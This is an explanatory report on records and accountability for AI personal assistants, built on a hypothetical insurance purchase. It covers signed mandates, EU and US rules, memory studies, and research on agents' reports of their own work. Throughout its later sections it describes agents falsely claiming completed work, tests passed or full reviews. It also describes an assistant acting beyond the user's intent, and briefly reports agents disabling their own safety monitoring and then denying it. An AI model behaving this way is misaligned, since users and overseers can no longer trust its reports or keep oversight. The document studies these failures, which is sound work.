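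Signed purchase mandates are meant to close that gap. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, is a technical standard for purchases by AI agents. In its original design, a user who is present approves the exact basket and price and signs them cryptographically as a "cart mandate". A user who wants the agent to buy later, in her absence, signs an "intent mandate" that sets conditions such as a type of product, a price limit and an expiry date. The card network and the bank receive a further mandate showing that an agent took part. Because each signature depends on the exact text, anyone who holds a copy can detect a later change.

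With such a mandate, Anna could show that a €500 purchase broke her €300 limit, even if the provider had deleted everything else. In her actual dispute, however, a mandate might count against her. If it permitted "home insurance, up to €300" and had no condition about floods, it would be good evidence that she authorised what the assistant bought. An intent mandate can also include the agent's paraphrase of the user's request, and a hurried user may sign it without noticing that it omits the condition she cared about.

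A mandate is therefore an excellent record of permission and price, but it doesn't record what the assistant read, which offers it rejected or where it sent Anna's claims history. A protocol that companies adopt voluntarily also gives her no legal right to a copy, so she should keep her own.

### Assistants that control devices

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives people access to the data that their connected products generate, from cars to washing machines. It defines a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and responds by providing access to other services or controlling connected products. Anna's assistant plainly fits that definition, but the access rules apply to it only to the extent that it interacts with a connected product or a related service, such as the app that controls a thermostat.

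The insurance purchase is outside the Data Act for that reason. But if Anna had a leak sensor and the assistant had muted its alarm in December, she could request the sensor's readings and the data on the assistant's interaction with it, including the information needed to interpret them. The company that holds the data must provide them free of charge, in a machine-readable format and, where feasible, in real time. It doesn't have to provide conclusions it derived from the data, so Anna probably couldn't obtain the model's reasons for muting the alarm.

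The Data Act sets no minimum storage period. Sellers must tell buyers in advance the intended retention period for data, where applicable. Under a recital, there should also be a retention policy that keeps the right of access effective. For products placed on the market after 12 September 2026, manufacturers must also build in easy access to the data.

These rules could still change, because the data part of the Digital Omnibus also amends the Data Act. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) warns that the less visible changes, including those on trade secrets, affect who can get data and on what conditions.

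### California and the Warner bill

California has privacy rules on automated decisions that resemble the European right to explanation. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision about a consumer must explain the decision on request. The business has to state why it used the technology, describe the technology's logic, and tell the consumer the outcome and how it used the output. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare.

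The final rules leave out insurance, which an earlier draft included. They also fit a personal assistant as poorly as Article 22 of the GDPR does, and for the same reason. A Californian in Anna's position would rely more on the state's general right to know what personal information a business has collected about her. According to a 2022 opinion by the state's attorney general, that right covers inferences such as the note on cheaper premiums. Neither right requires the business to log each action.

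On June 29, 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which he has since introduced as Senate bill 5051, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill focuses on agents for online shopping and similar activities, and would require large platforms to give them access on the same terms as the users they represent. Tech Policy Press links the bill to the hope that independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative design.

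In return, the agents would take on duties that closely follow agency law. According to the summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), they would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and avoid foreseeable harm to the user. They would also have to keep real-time records of their actions and give these to the user, unless she had told the agent to delete them. None of the European laws above gives the user of an ordinary assistant as clear a right to such records.

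The bill isn't law, and its reach may be limited. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office describes the agent as the user's authorised representative on a large online platform, and an insurer's own website probably isn't one. The duty to provide a record is also useful only if the record is reliable. If the agent could meet that duty with a list the model had written, Anna might receive her real-time record promptly and in full, and still read that the assistant had renewed her insurance.

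## What the assistant remembers, and how much the user can see

The line "Renewed your home insurance" can also enter the assistant's memory, and the assistant may later repeat it without checking the execution log. Memory also matters to Anna's dispute because the purchase began with a saved note about her.

### How past events reach a later session

ChatGPT has the best-documented assistant memory, and a dot starts with context from it. Information about past events can reach the model through saved entries, background profiles, searches of old chats, and compaction.

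A saved entry is a short note that the model writes during a chat by calling a memory tool. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, explains that saved memories date from April 2024 and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. The model rewords what the user said when it writes the note. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a reporter who once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. Since then, ChatGPT has remembered that the reporter doesn't care for lentils. That may be true, but someone might also leave out lentils because a guest can't eat them.

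Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also had a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that combines information from many chats into a profile. The version released in June 2026 also revises the profile as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. This stops ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who has flown home. But if the process relies on the date alone, it will record a cancelled trip as one the user took. The same error could turn an assistant's plan to cancel a contract into a record that it had cancelled it.

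OpenAI's own tests give a rough idea of how well ChatGPT's memory works. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the 2026 version scored 82.8% on recalling facts, 71.3% on following preferences and 75.1% on staying accurate over time, up from 67.9%, 55.3% and 52.2% a year earlier. The improvement is large, but a score of 75% still means many errors for a system that spends money. The tests are based on ChatGPT's answers, so a low score can mean that the profile was wrong or that the model didn't use a correct one.

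The assistant can also search old chats and put the passages it finds into the model's input. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, says that ChatGPT does this only when the context seems likely to improve a response, and that it can also draw on files and connected email. A search can return the user's exact words, so it may be more accurate than a note. But old chats also contain the model's replies. A search of Anna's chats for "home insurance" could return the weekly summary, and the assistant would then repeat its own overclaim as if it had looked up the facts.

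Within a single long task, compaction replaces the earlier part of the session with the model's own summary. Suppose this happened after Anna's assistant had loaded page 1 of the new policy but not the exclusions on page 6. The model could easily summarize this as "Read the new policy terms", and it would then have no sign that it had missed the exclusions and no reason to go back.

In a second compaction, the model would summarize a text that already includes its first summary. An early mistake can therefore survive while more details disappear. As an illustration, if a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each round, it would have a 59% chance of surviving five. Real losses won't be that regular, because a model tries to keep what looks important. That would not have helped Anna, since a flood exclusion may not look important to a model that is comparing prices. (OpenAI's memory scores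 don't measure compaction.)

None of these processes uses the execution log unless the provider gives the model access to it. Later sessions rely mostly on text that the model wrote or selected.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied real memory entries from regular ChatGPT users, who requested their data under the GDPR's right of access and donated the files. About a third of the participants were in the United States, and most of the rest were in Europe. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The researchers analysed files from 80 people and found 2,050 memory entries, which came from 65 of them. The files included the model's calls to the memory tool, so the researchers could trace each entry to the user message that preceded it.

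Only 84 memory entries, or 4.1%, followed a message with wording such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the rest on its own. A keyword search will miss some requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change the finding. That low share fits poorly with OpenAI's description of saved memories as relying on strong cues.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the content. By its labels, 52% of the entries contained psychological information, and 73% of those recorded a preference, wish or goal, as Anna's note on cheaper premiums would. 7% of the entries contained data the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, most often about health.

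GPT-4o classified only 28% of the entries as containing personal data. The share that meets the legal definition is surely higher, because a saved preference is personal data too.

The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each entry with the user's full history and rate how well it matched what the user had said. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with nearly all of its ratings. Some low ratings were wrong because the information came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't have. In other cases, ChatGPT had saved something the user hadn't said. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked it to give someone a more interesting occupation than travel writer, and it saved that the person was a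 creative director at a sustainable fashion brand, a detail that presumably came from ChatGPT's own reply.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the entries represent most conversations faithfully. That conclusion seems fair for a chatbot, where a wrong guess about music leads to a bad recommendation. It is less reassuring for an assistant that can buy things, because almost a quarter of the entries went beyond what the user had said.

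The test was also generous, since the "full history" included earlier memory entries. If ChatGPT saved a wrong guess in March and repeated it in May, the March entry would count as support for the May one. When GPT-4o saw only the message that triggered an entry, its average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.4 out of 5. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, has the same weakness because it measures how many of an entry's words appear anywhere in that full history. The figure falls to 47% when entries are compared with the triggering message alone, although some of the drop is because a shorter text has fewer words to match.

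### Symptoms stored as lasting conditions

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) audited ChatGPT exports collected in February 2026 from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The exports contained 7,051 memory logs from 766 users. Only 4.64% of the logs came after a direct command from the user, even though the researchers searched for such commands in several languages and allowed for spelling mistakes.

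In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella counted 12,112 entries from 766 users, apparently in the same donated data. Users had requested only 0.6% of the entries. Garimella used GPT-5 to label them and calls the analysis a first pass. The exact share depends on the method, as the two counts show, but in all three studies ChatGPT created more than 95% of the entries without being asked.

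The health audit's most important finding for an assistant is that some memory entries recorded temporary problems as standing facts. Someone who asks about a cough usually has it that week, but Zaman and Hoque cite an entry describing a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough". Another entry recorded that a user's electricity had been disconnected, as if this were permanent. An assistant that later filled in a health insurance application could declare a cough that had cleared up months before.

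They didn't count how often this happened, and they reworded the examples to protect the users. Their figures suggest that ChatGPT often didn't save symptoms at all. Symptoms were the main subject of 16% of the chats with health information, but only 4.3% of the health-related memories.

Their finding that 41% of memory logs contained health disclosures is also doubtful. Most of these logs recorded details such as age, gender or occupation. At least 1,608 of the 2,899 also received the lowest risk score, which the researchers defined as text with no personal health data or only general questions. The audit is good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes stores a passing complaint as a lasting condition, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

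The audit covers only OpenAI's older memory system, and OpenAI designed the newer one partly to fix outdated entries. But the background process can use an end date for a trip to Singapore, while a cough or annoyance about an insurance bill doesn't come with one.

### What five assistants reveal when asked

Those studies could examine only the entries that appeared in ChatGPT's exports. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested from the outside whether providers keep more than they show, by giving five assistants invented personal details and then trying to retrieve those details.

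They created two fictional people, using a list of 83 kinds of detail that ranged from favourite food to bank account. They chose unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026, they entered these details into free accounts during ordinary tasks such as editing an email, without asking the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but not the memory. Finally, they read the memory page, asked a general question ("What do you remember about me?"), and asked about each detail separately.

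| Assistant | Shown on the memory page | Given in answer to the general question | Given in answer to specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page did. ChatGPT's page showed little more than half of what the model could reveal. Simply asking the assistant what it remembers worked worse than reading the page for both ChatGPT and Claude.

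Claude's page and its answers to specific questions each revealed 21 of the 26 details that the three checks found together, so neither was complete.

Copilot's page wasn't empty in another test, where the researchers pasted in text that contained the details along with words such as "remember". It showed 39.8% of the details. The page may therefore be better at showing what a user seems to have asked Copilot to save than what Copilot picked up unprompted. Anna would need it to be better at showing what was picked up unprompted, since she already knows what she asked for.

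Because the values were so unusual, a correct answer is strong evidence that the provider still holds the detail somewhere the model can reach, though it doesn't prove where. Jarin and colleagues argue that the assistants have internal memory that users can't see, but the answers could also have come from remnants of the deleted chats. In a further test, the researchers deleted the saved memories as well and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still revealed the right detail in 26.7% of its answers to specific questions, and Copilot in 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Hidden memory and slow deletion could explain this result equally well. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems. Repeating the test after a few months would help distinguish the two explanations.

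An assistant's failure to answer proves even less about what it has stored. In one case, Copilot responded that it had not stored a fictional user's date of birth, but gave the date when the prompt was worded differently. The percentages may have changed since the summer. OpenAI, for example, was replacing its memory system during the test. The sample was also small, with two invented people on free accounts.

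Anna could copy the method and ask her assistant specific questions, but it might answer by guessing, a problem the researchers avoided. If she asked whether it remembered that she prefers cheaper premiums, it could easily say yes without having a note of it, because most people prefer them. She would do better to ask an open question about insurance and to request her stored data under Article 15, which covers hidden entries as well as visible ones.

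### The files Muse keeps on users and their contacts

Meta's Muse keeps files on users and the people in their lives. For TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Harry Booth analysed Muse's internal instructions, which require it to update these files every hour using the chats, messages and emails it has read. The files cover how the user and a contact met, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their circle. Muse also analyses the day's conversations each night, and is supposed to infer goals the user hasn't stated and learn which prompts work best on that person. One example in the instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

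The contacts don't have to use Muse. ChatGPT also stores information about other people, though on a smaller scale. Garimella found that 5.8% of the saved entries identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a colleague or an ex-partner. Those entries seem to be a by-product of saving facts about the user, whereas Muse is instructed to keep files on contacts. If Anna used Muse, it could have a page on her sister that neither of them asked for.

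Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said Muse remembers what matters most to users, including information about others that they "choose to share". The spokesperson added that users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things. Meta also says it doesn't share the data with its advertising system or with other users' agents, although it uses lessons from them, with identifying details removed, to improve the product.

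The reply answers part of the criticism. Users choose to connect their inboxes, and an assistant that can't tell a user's sister from her landlord wouldn't be much use. But someone who connects an inbox with ten years of mail hasn't considered each message in it, and the people who wrote those messages made no choice about Muse. The promise that Muse will forget is also narrower than it sounds. According to TIME, the original message may stay in the chat, and the instructions tell Muse not to point this out.

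In another respect, Muse is more open than its competitors. Users can read its files and session logs through a file browser and export a copy of the files. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs wrote that the company wants people to be able to explore them, though TIME doubts that most users know they can. This access also let TIME examine the instructions, which are good evidence of what Meta wants Muse to record but don't show how accurate the files are or how much a typical one contains.

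### How one remark led to a purchase

The same processes could have led from Anna's remark in July to a purchase in September. The wording below is invented, like the rest of her case.

| When | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July, Anna's chat | "My home insurance has gone up again" | |
| July, saved entry | "User prefers cheaper insurance premiums" | A complaint became a preference |
| August, background profile | "User wants to keep household costs low" | The preference now covers every bill, and the link to the chat is gone |
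| September, web search | "cheapest home insurance" | The preference became the test for choosing a policy |
| October, background profile | "User switched to cheaper home insurance in September 2026" | The assistant's decision became Anna's |

The saved entry resembles the one about Nirvana. It is a reasonable guess, and GPT-4o might well have rated it a logical inference. But someone who complains about a price usually wants the same thing for less money. That condition is missing from the entry because Anna had never needed to state it.

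Using the note in September would also have been normal behaviour. OpenAI says ChatGPT can use remembered details to write better search queries, for example by including a user's diet when looking for a restaurant. OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to "take actions that are consistent with" a stated preference, and gives the example of a vegetarian user. A vegetarian wants every meal to be meat-free, but whether someone who likes low prices wants the lowest one depends on what she has to give up for it. A memory system that stores both as simple preferences doesn't record this difference.

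The October entry could cause trouble when the next policy comes up for renewal. The assistant would find a preference for low costs and a past purchase that seems to confirm it. But the assistant made that purchase because of the preference, so the purchase is not independent evidence of what Anna wants. If she tried to explain the flood cover to a new assistant that had imported this profile, she would be arguing against what looks like her own past choice.

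### What a memory page and a data export show

A memory page shows what the assistant's memory contains now, and often only part of it. OpenAI acknowledges that the page in ChatGPT's newer system is a summary that can leave out less relevant details or details from sources it doesn't list individually. Users who switch back to the older system get a list of separate entries, with a version history on some plans. Without such a history, Anna would see the December wording of her profile but not what it contained in September.

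She may also have missed the entry when ChatGPT saved it. When Zaman and Hoque tried this, the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear.

The page lets her correct the profile, but "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to something less often and leaves the source in place. If she turned memory off and then on again, ChatGPT could create new memories from the old chats. To remove the preference permanently, she would also have to delete the July chat, which is the best evidence of what she actually said.

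A data export mainly shows conversations. The exports that Dash and colleagues studied were unusually useful because they linked each memory entry to the message that triggered it. Anna could have used one to find both the note and the remark behind it. This may no longer be possible. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they could tell, current ChatGPT exports contain no memory entries, and they found no memory field in Claude or Gemini exports either. For its education accounts, OpenAI lists conversations, files and metadata as part of an export, but not memories. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export also can't restore a chat that the user has already deleted.

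The newer memory system makes it harder to restore the missing link between a memory and its source. One message triggered each saved entry, but a background profile draws on many chats and changes over time. The provider could still record which chats contributed to each statement, but only by building this into the process that writes the profile.

Suppose Anna's memory page has a note about low household costs and her export contains the July remark. Together they suggest why the assistant changed her insurer. But neither records when the software gave the note to the model, or for which task, so both would look the same if the assistant had never used the note and had acted only on her standing instruction to monitor the household bills.

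ChatGPT partly addresses this with a feature called Sources, which appears under some responses and lists chats, memories, files or emails that helped to personalize the answer. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* notes that users can edit or delete that context. OpenAI cautions that the list may not include every factor. The list is also attached to a chat response, but an assistant may buy a policy when no chat is open. Muse's session logs could go further if they record which files the model read before each action. To connect the July remark to the September payment, Anna needs a log entry like that, with the time, the task and the exact wording of the note the model received.

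## How accurate agents' reports of their own work are

Without a log entry like that, Anna has to rely on the assistant's message, "Renewed your home insurance and saved €84". In 2026, several research groups compared statements of this kind with the logs behind them. Most studied coding agents, which write and change software for programmers. Their percentages don't apply directly to an assistant that buys insurance, but it may well make the same kinds of mistakes.

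### Three faults in one sentence

Anna's seven-word summary has three faults. It overclaims with "renewed", it omits facts such as the two mailings of her claims history, and it misleads with a true statement. The new premium is €84 lower than the old one, but "saved" suggests that she is getting the same cover for less money, and part of the difference may be the price of the flood cover she lost.

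Anna can catch the overclaim by checking only the log entry for the purchase. Catching the omissions requires someone to go through the whole log and decide which entries matter to her. The €84 matches the figures in the log exactly, so someone can recognize it as misleading only if they also know what Anna would conclude from it. Researchers have therefore measured overclaims best, omissions crudely and misleading true statements hardly at all.

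An assistant can depart from its instructions and still report faithfully. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as faithful if the agent had to use a substitute source and clearly disclosed it. By that standard, "I moved you to a cheaper insurer" would have been a faithful report of the switch.

### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in a public collection of 5,851 sessions, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and had a language model split it into separate claims. They define omission as:

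omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Reports are scored from 0, for mentioning every action, to 1, for mentioning none. The average over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

The omission figure makes the reports seem less complete than they are, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so even if all four claims were accurate, omission would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. A claim like "updated all twelve files" counts for only one action, although the reader learns about twelve.

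The second measure, recoverability, estimates how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. The researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the text implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They then scored the list against the log with F1, a standard measure of overlap:

F1 = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions in the reconstruction + actions in the log)

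The average F1 score was 0.202 and the median 0.143, where a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Log length also explains much of this result. If a log has 59 actions and the model lists one correct action for each of four claims, F1 is 8/63, or 0.13.

If Anna's September log has 40 actions, the two claims in her summary can match at most two of them, so its omission is at least 0.95. A summary that named the purchase from the new insurer, the cancellation and both mailings would match four, for an omission of 0.90. The score would barely change, yet Anna would know most of what she needed. The measure shows that reports are short compared with the work, but not whether they leave out the things that matter.

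The study also found, more usefully for someone in Anna's position, that thin reports were about as common after good sessions as after bad ones. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and recoverability didn't depend on how far the agent had strayed from its plan. So a user can't judge whether a session went well by how detailed the report is.

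### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used the agents' written plans to test whether reports describe the work or the intention. They first measured how far each agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps)

Other actions may come in between. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. An agent should change its plan when it learns something along the way, so abandoning steps is not in itself a fault.

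The researchers then calculated the share of claims in each report that fitted the plan, and subtracted the share that fitted the log. They call the result "repair". Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then reads another file instead of running the tests, but reports that it made the edit and that the tests pass. Both claims fit the plan but only the edit fits the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

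Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), and where agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports resembled the plan more than the work.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Repair can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log. A departure doesn't guarantee positive repair, since the report could still follow the log. The drift at high divergence is therefore real evidence, though it comes from a coarse measure that compares the order of six types of action and doesn't check whether each statement is true.

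Some claims that the researchers checked by hand show more clearly what can go wrong:

- One agent reported "All tests pass." Its log contained twelve actions that read files or ran commands, and every command merely searched the text of the test files. None of them ran a test.
- Another reported "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local", meaning that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project. Its log ended with commands that only display the state of the changes, and contained no push.

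Both agents reported a result that would normally follow from the work they were doing, but neither had taken the step that produces it. Anna's summary looks similar. The errand was to deal with a policy that was about to expire, which people ordinarily call "renewing" it, and the assistant kept that word after doing something else.

(The study also counted unsupported claims, but the automatic judge behind that count agreed poorly with hand checks, so the researchers draw no conclusion from it.)

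### Claims to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent opened every file it was supposed to review, which can be checked against a log. Its test, OverclaimBench, consists of five reviews that each end in a one-page brief. The agent audits the security of a billing service, checks an infrastructure configuration, decides whether to release a payments service, vets 240 files of mathematical proofs, and turns a software team's backlog into a work plan.

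Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The researchers didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and every collection fit within each commercial model's context window. The agents also had instructions to report how they had scoped their reviews.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to that file reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the unopened files in 27.5%. Across all 1,140 runs, 622 reports (55%) were misleading.

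| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete runs that falsely claimed a full review | Incomplete runs that misled in either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 85% |
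| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 96% |

The models' reports were misleading in different ways. When Opus 5 had missed files, its report either disclosed this or falsely stated that it had read everything. Grok-4.6's reports seldom contained a false claim but usually didn't mention the files it had missed. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more likely than the others to disclose an incomplete review.

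Several of these agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work separately and report back. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 87% to 97%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But when a review was incomplete, the report was more likely to mislead the reader about it, with the rate rising from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, and reports that admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12. Subagents still helped the reader overall, because more of the work got done.

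The researchers planted between one and four serious defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reports success while it silently fails. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, so the false claims may not account for the whole gap. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their readers knew to look further.

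Opening a file didn't guarantee an accurate report either. In a follow-up check, the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off. In some runs, the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form as if the file had contained the standard argument, and wrote that it had checked the proof line by line. An assistant could make the same mistake with a home insurance policy by describing what such policies usually cover instead of what the user's policy covers.

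These rates are for long, tedious work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, and they note that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the test is too lenient for Anna's purposes in one respect, because it would have counted the new terms as opened even though her assistant read only page 1.

### False claims in everyday coding work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for false claims that agents made during ordinary work. They took their sessions from the same public collection as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the two studies are not fully independent.

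They started with cases where a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four kinds. The last column of the table gives an invented example of each kind, based on Anna's case.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example from the study | What Anna might read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had sent the changes to the wrong place | "Renewed your home insurance" |
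| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 open tasks, when the folder held ten | "Compared five offers", when it had compared two |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One component named as the cause of missing sound, though no test had isolated it | "Your premium rose because of last year's claim", when the insurer had given no reason |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version "deployed and healthy", based on a check of the old one | "Flood damage is covered", based on the old policy |

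The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one kind. The shares describe errors that users noticed, and errors that are harder to notice may be distributed differently. In many cases the agent had done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it sent them to the wrong place.

To find out how common such claims are, the researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports about work. One researcher compared the claims with the session's records, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

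Yang and colleagues say this describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection. The true share in the sample could be higher, because they counted reports as clean when they couldn't resolve the doubtful claims in them. But not every unfaithful claim does harm. In one report, the agent promised a list with "infinite scroll", but the page had a "Load more" button.

After challenging a claim, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with the problem, and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding or running tools, though the median was about six minutes. These times exclude what users spent reading and thinking between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions, though some were surely annoyed by the broken software as much as by the report. The study couldn't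 measure the harm from false claims that nobody challenged, which in Anna's case would include three months without flood cover.

If each report independently has a 37.24% chance of containing an unfaithful claim, the chance that ten reports contain none is 0.6276 to the tenth power, or about 1%.

One user's reports are probably not independent, however, because they come from the same assistant doing similar tasks with the same saved notes. If the assistant wrongly saves "renewed" to its memory, it may repeat the error in later reports, while a user with simple errands may get clean reports for months. In the extreme case, some users would get only faulty reports and the rest only clean ones, so 63% of users would have ten clean reports in a row. The study can't determine where the true share falls between 1% and 63%, because it sampled at most one report from each session.

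The rate could also be much lower for household errands. But even if only one weekly summary in twenty contained a false claim, and the summaries were independent, the chance of a full year without a false claim would be about 7%.

### Customer service and personal errands

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied tasks that are closer to Anna's. One part of the study uses 9,876 recorded runs in which agents from eight model families served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program checked the company's database after each run. Advani calls it "false success" when the agent told the customer it had done something, such as processing a refund, but the database showed that the task had failed.

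The agents failed in 1,730 runs. False success made up 45% of the failures at the airline and 47% at the shop, but only 3% at the telecoms company. As a share of all runs, including successful ones, false success occurred in about 10% at the airline and the shop, and in well under 1% at the telecoms company. In the telecoms tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer could check the state of the device directly. Advani suggests that independent checking may reduce false success, but notes that a single such setting can't establish the cause.

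The other part of the study covers email, calendars, payments, music and shopping, much like the work of a personal assistant. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, it recorded success in 75.8%. This figure excludes runs that ended without a verdict and agents designed to record success every time they finished. This part of the study also used the oldest models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The result shows that the problem exists outside coding, but it is a poor guide to how often today's assistants misreport a task.

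Neither part would have caught Anna's problem if the assistant's task was simply to arrange cheaper home insurance. The new policy exists and the payment went through, so a program checking the database would record a success. Advani cites a separate study by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of apparently successful customer-service runs involved a breach of procedure, such as a skipped check. Buying a policy without reading the exclusions seems to be the same kind of breach.

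Users' accounts confirm that agents sometimes report work they didn't do, although these accounts can't show how often this happens. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents, several of them devoted to coding, and identified 6,623 descriptions of an agent failing its user. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent had reported actions it never took, which was the fourth most common of 23 kinds of failure. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

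People can only post about failures they notice. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of the failures, and the kinds rated most serious tended to be those rated hardest to notice. False reports of completed actions ranked as both serious and hard to notice, so counts of complaints probably miss many of them.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

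### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their cards, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. Anthropic has also acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them, which fits the results of the subagent experiment.

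Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports the most encouraging figure, which comes from Anthropic's June card for Fable 5. The card rated 4.6% of the model's code summaries as dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in OverclaimBench, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reports were misleading. Both figures can be right because the tasks differ, so a user shouldn't assume that a model with a low rate on one kind of report will have a low rate on another.

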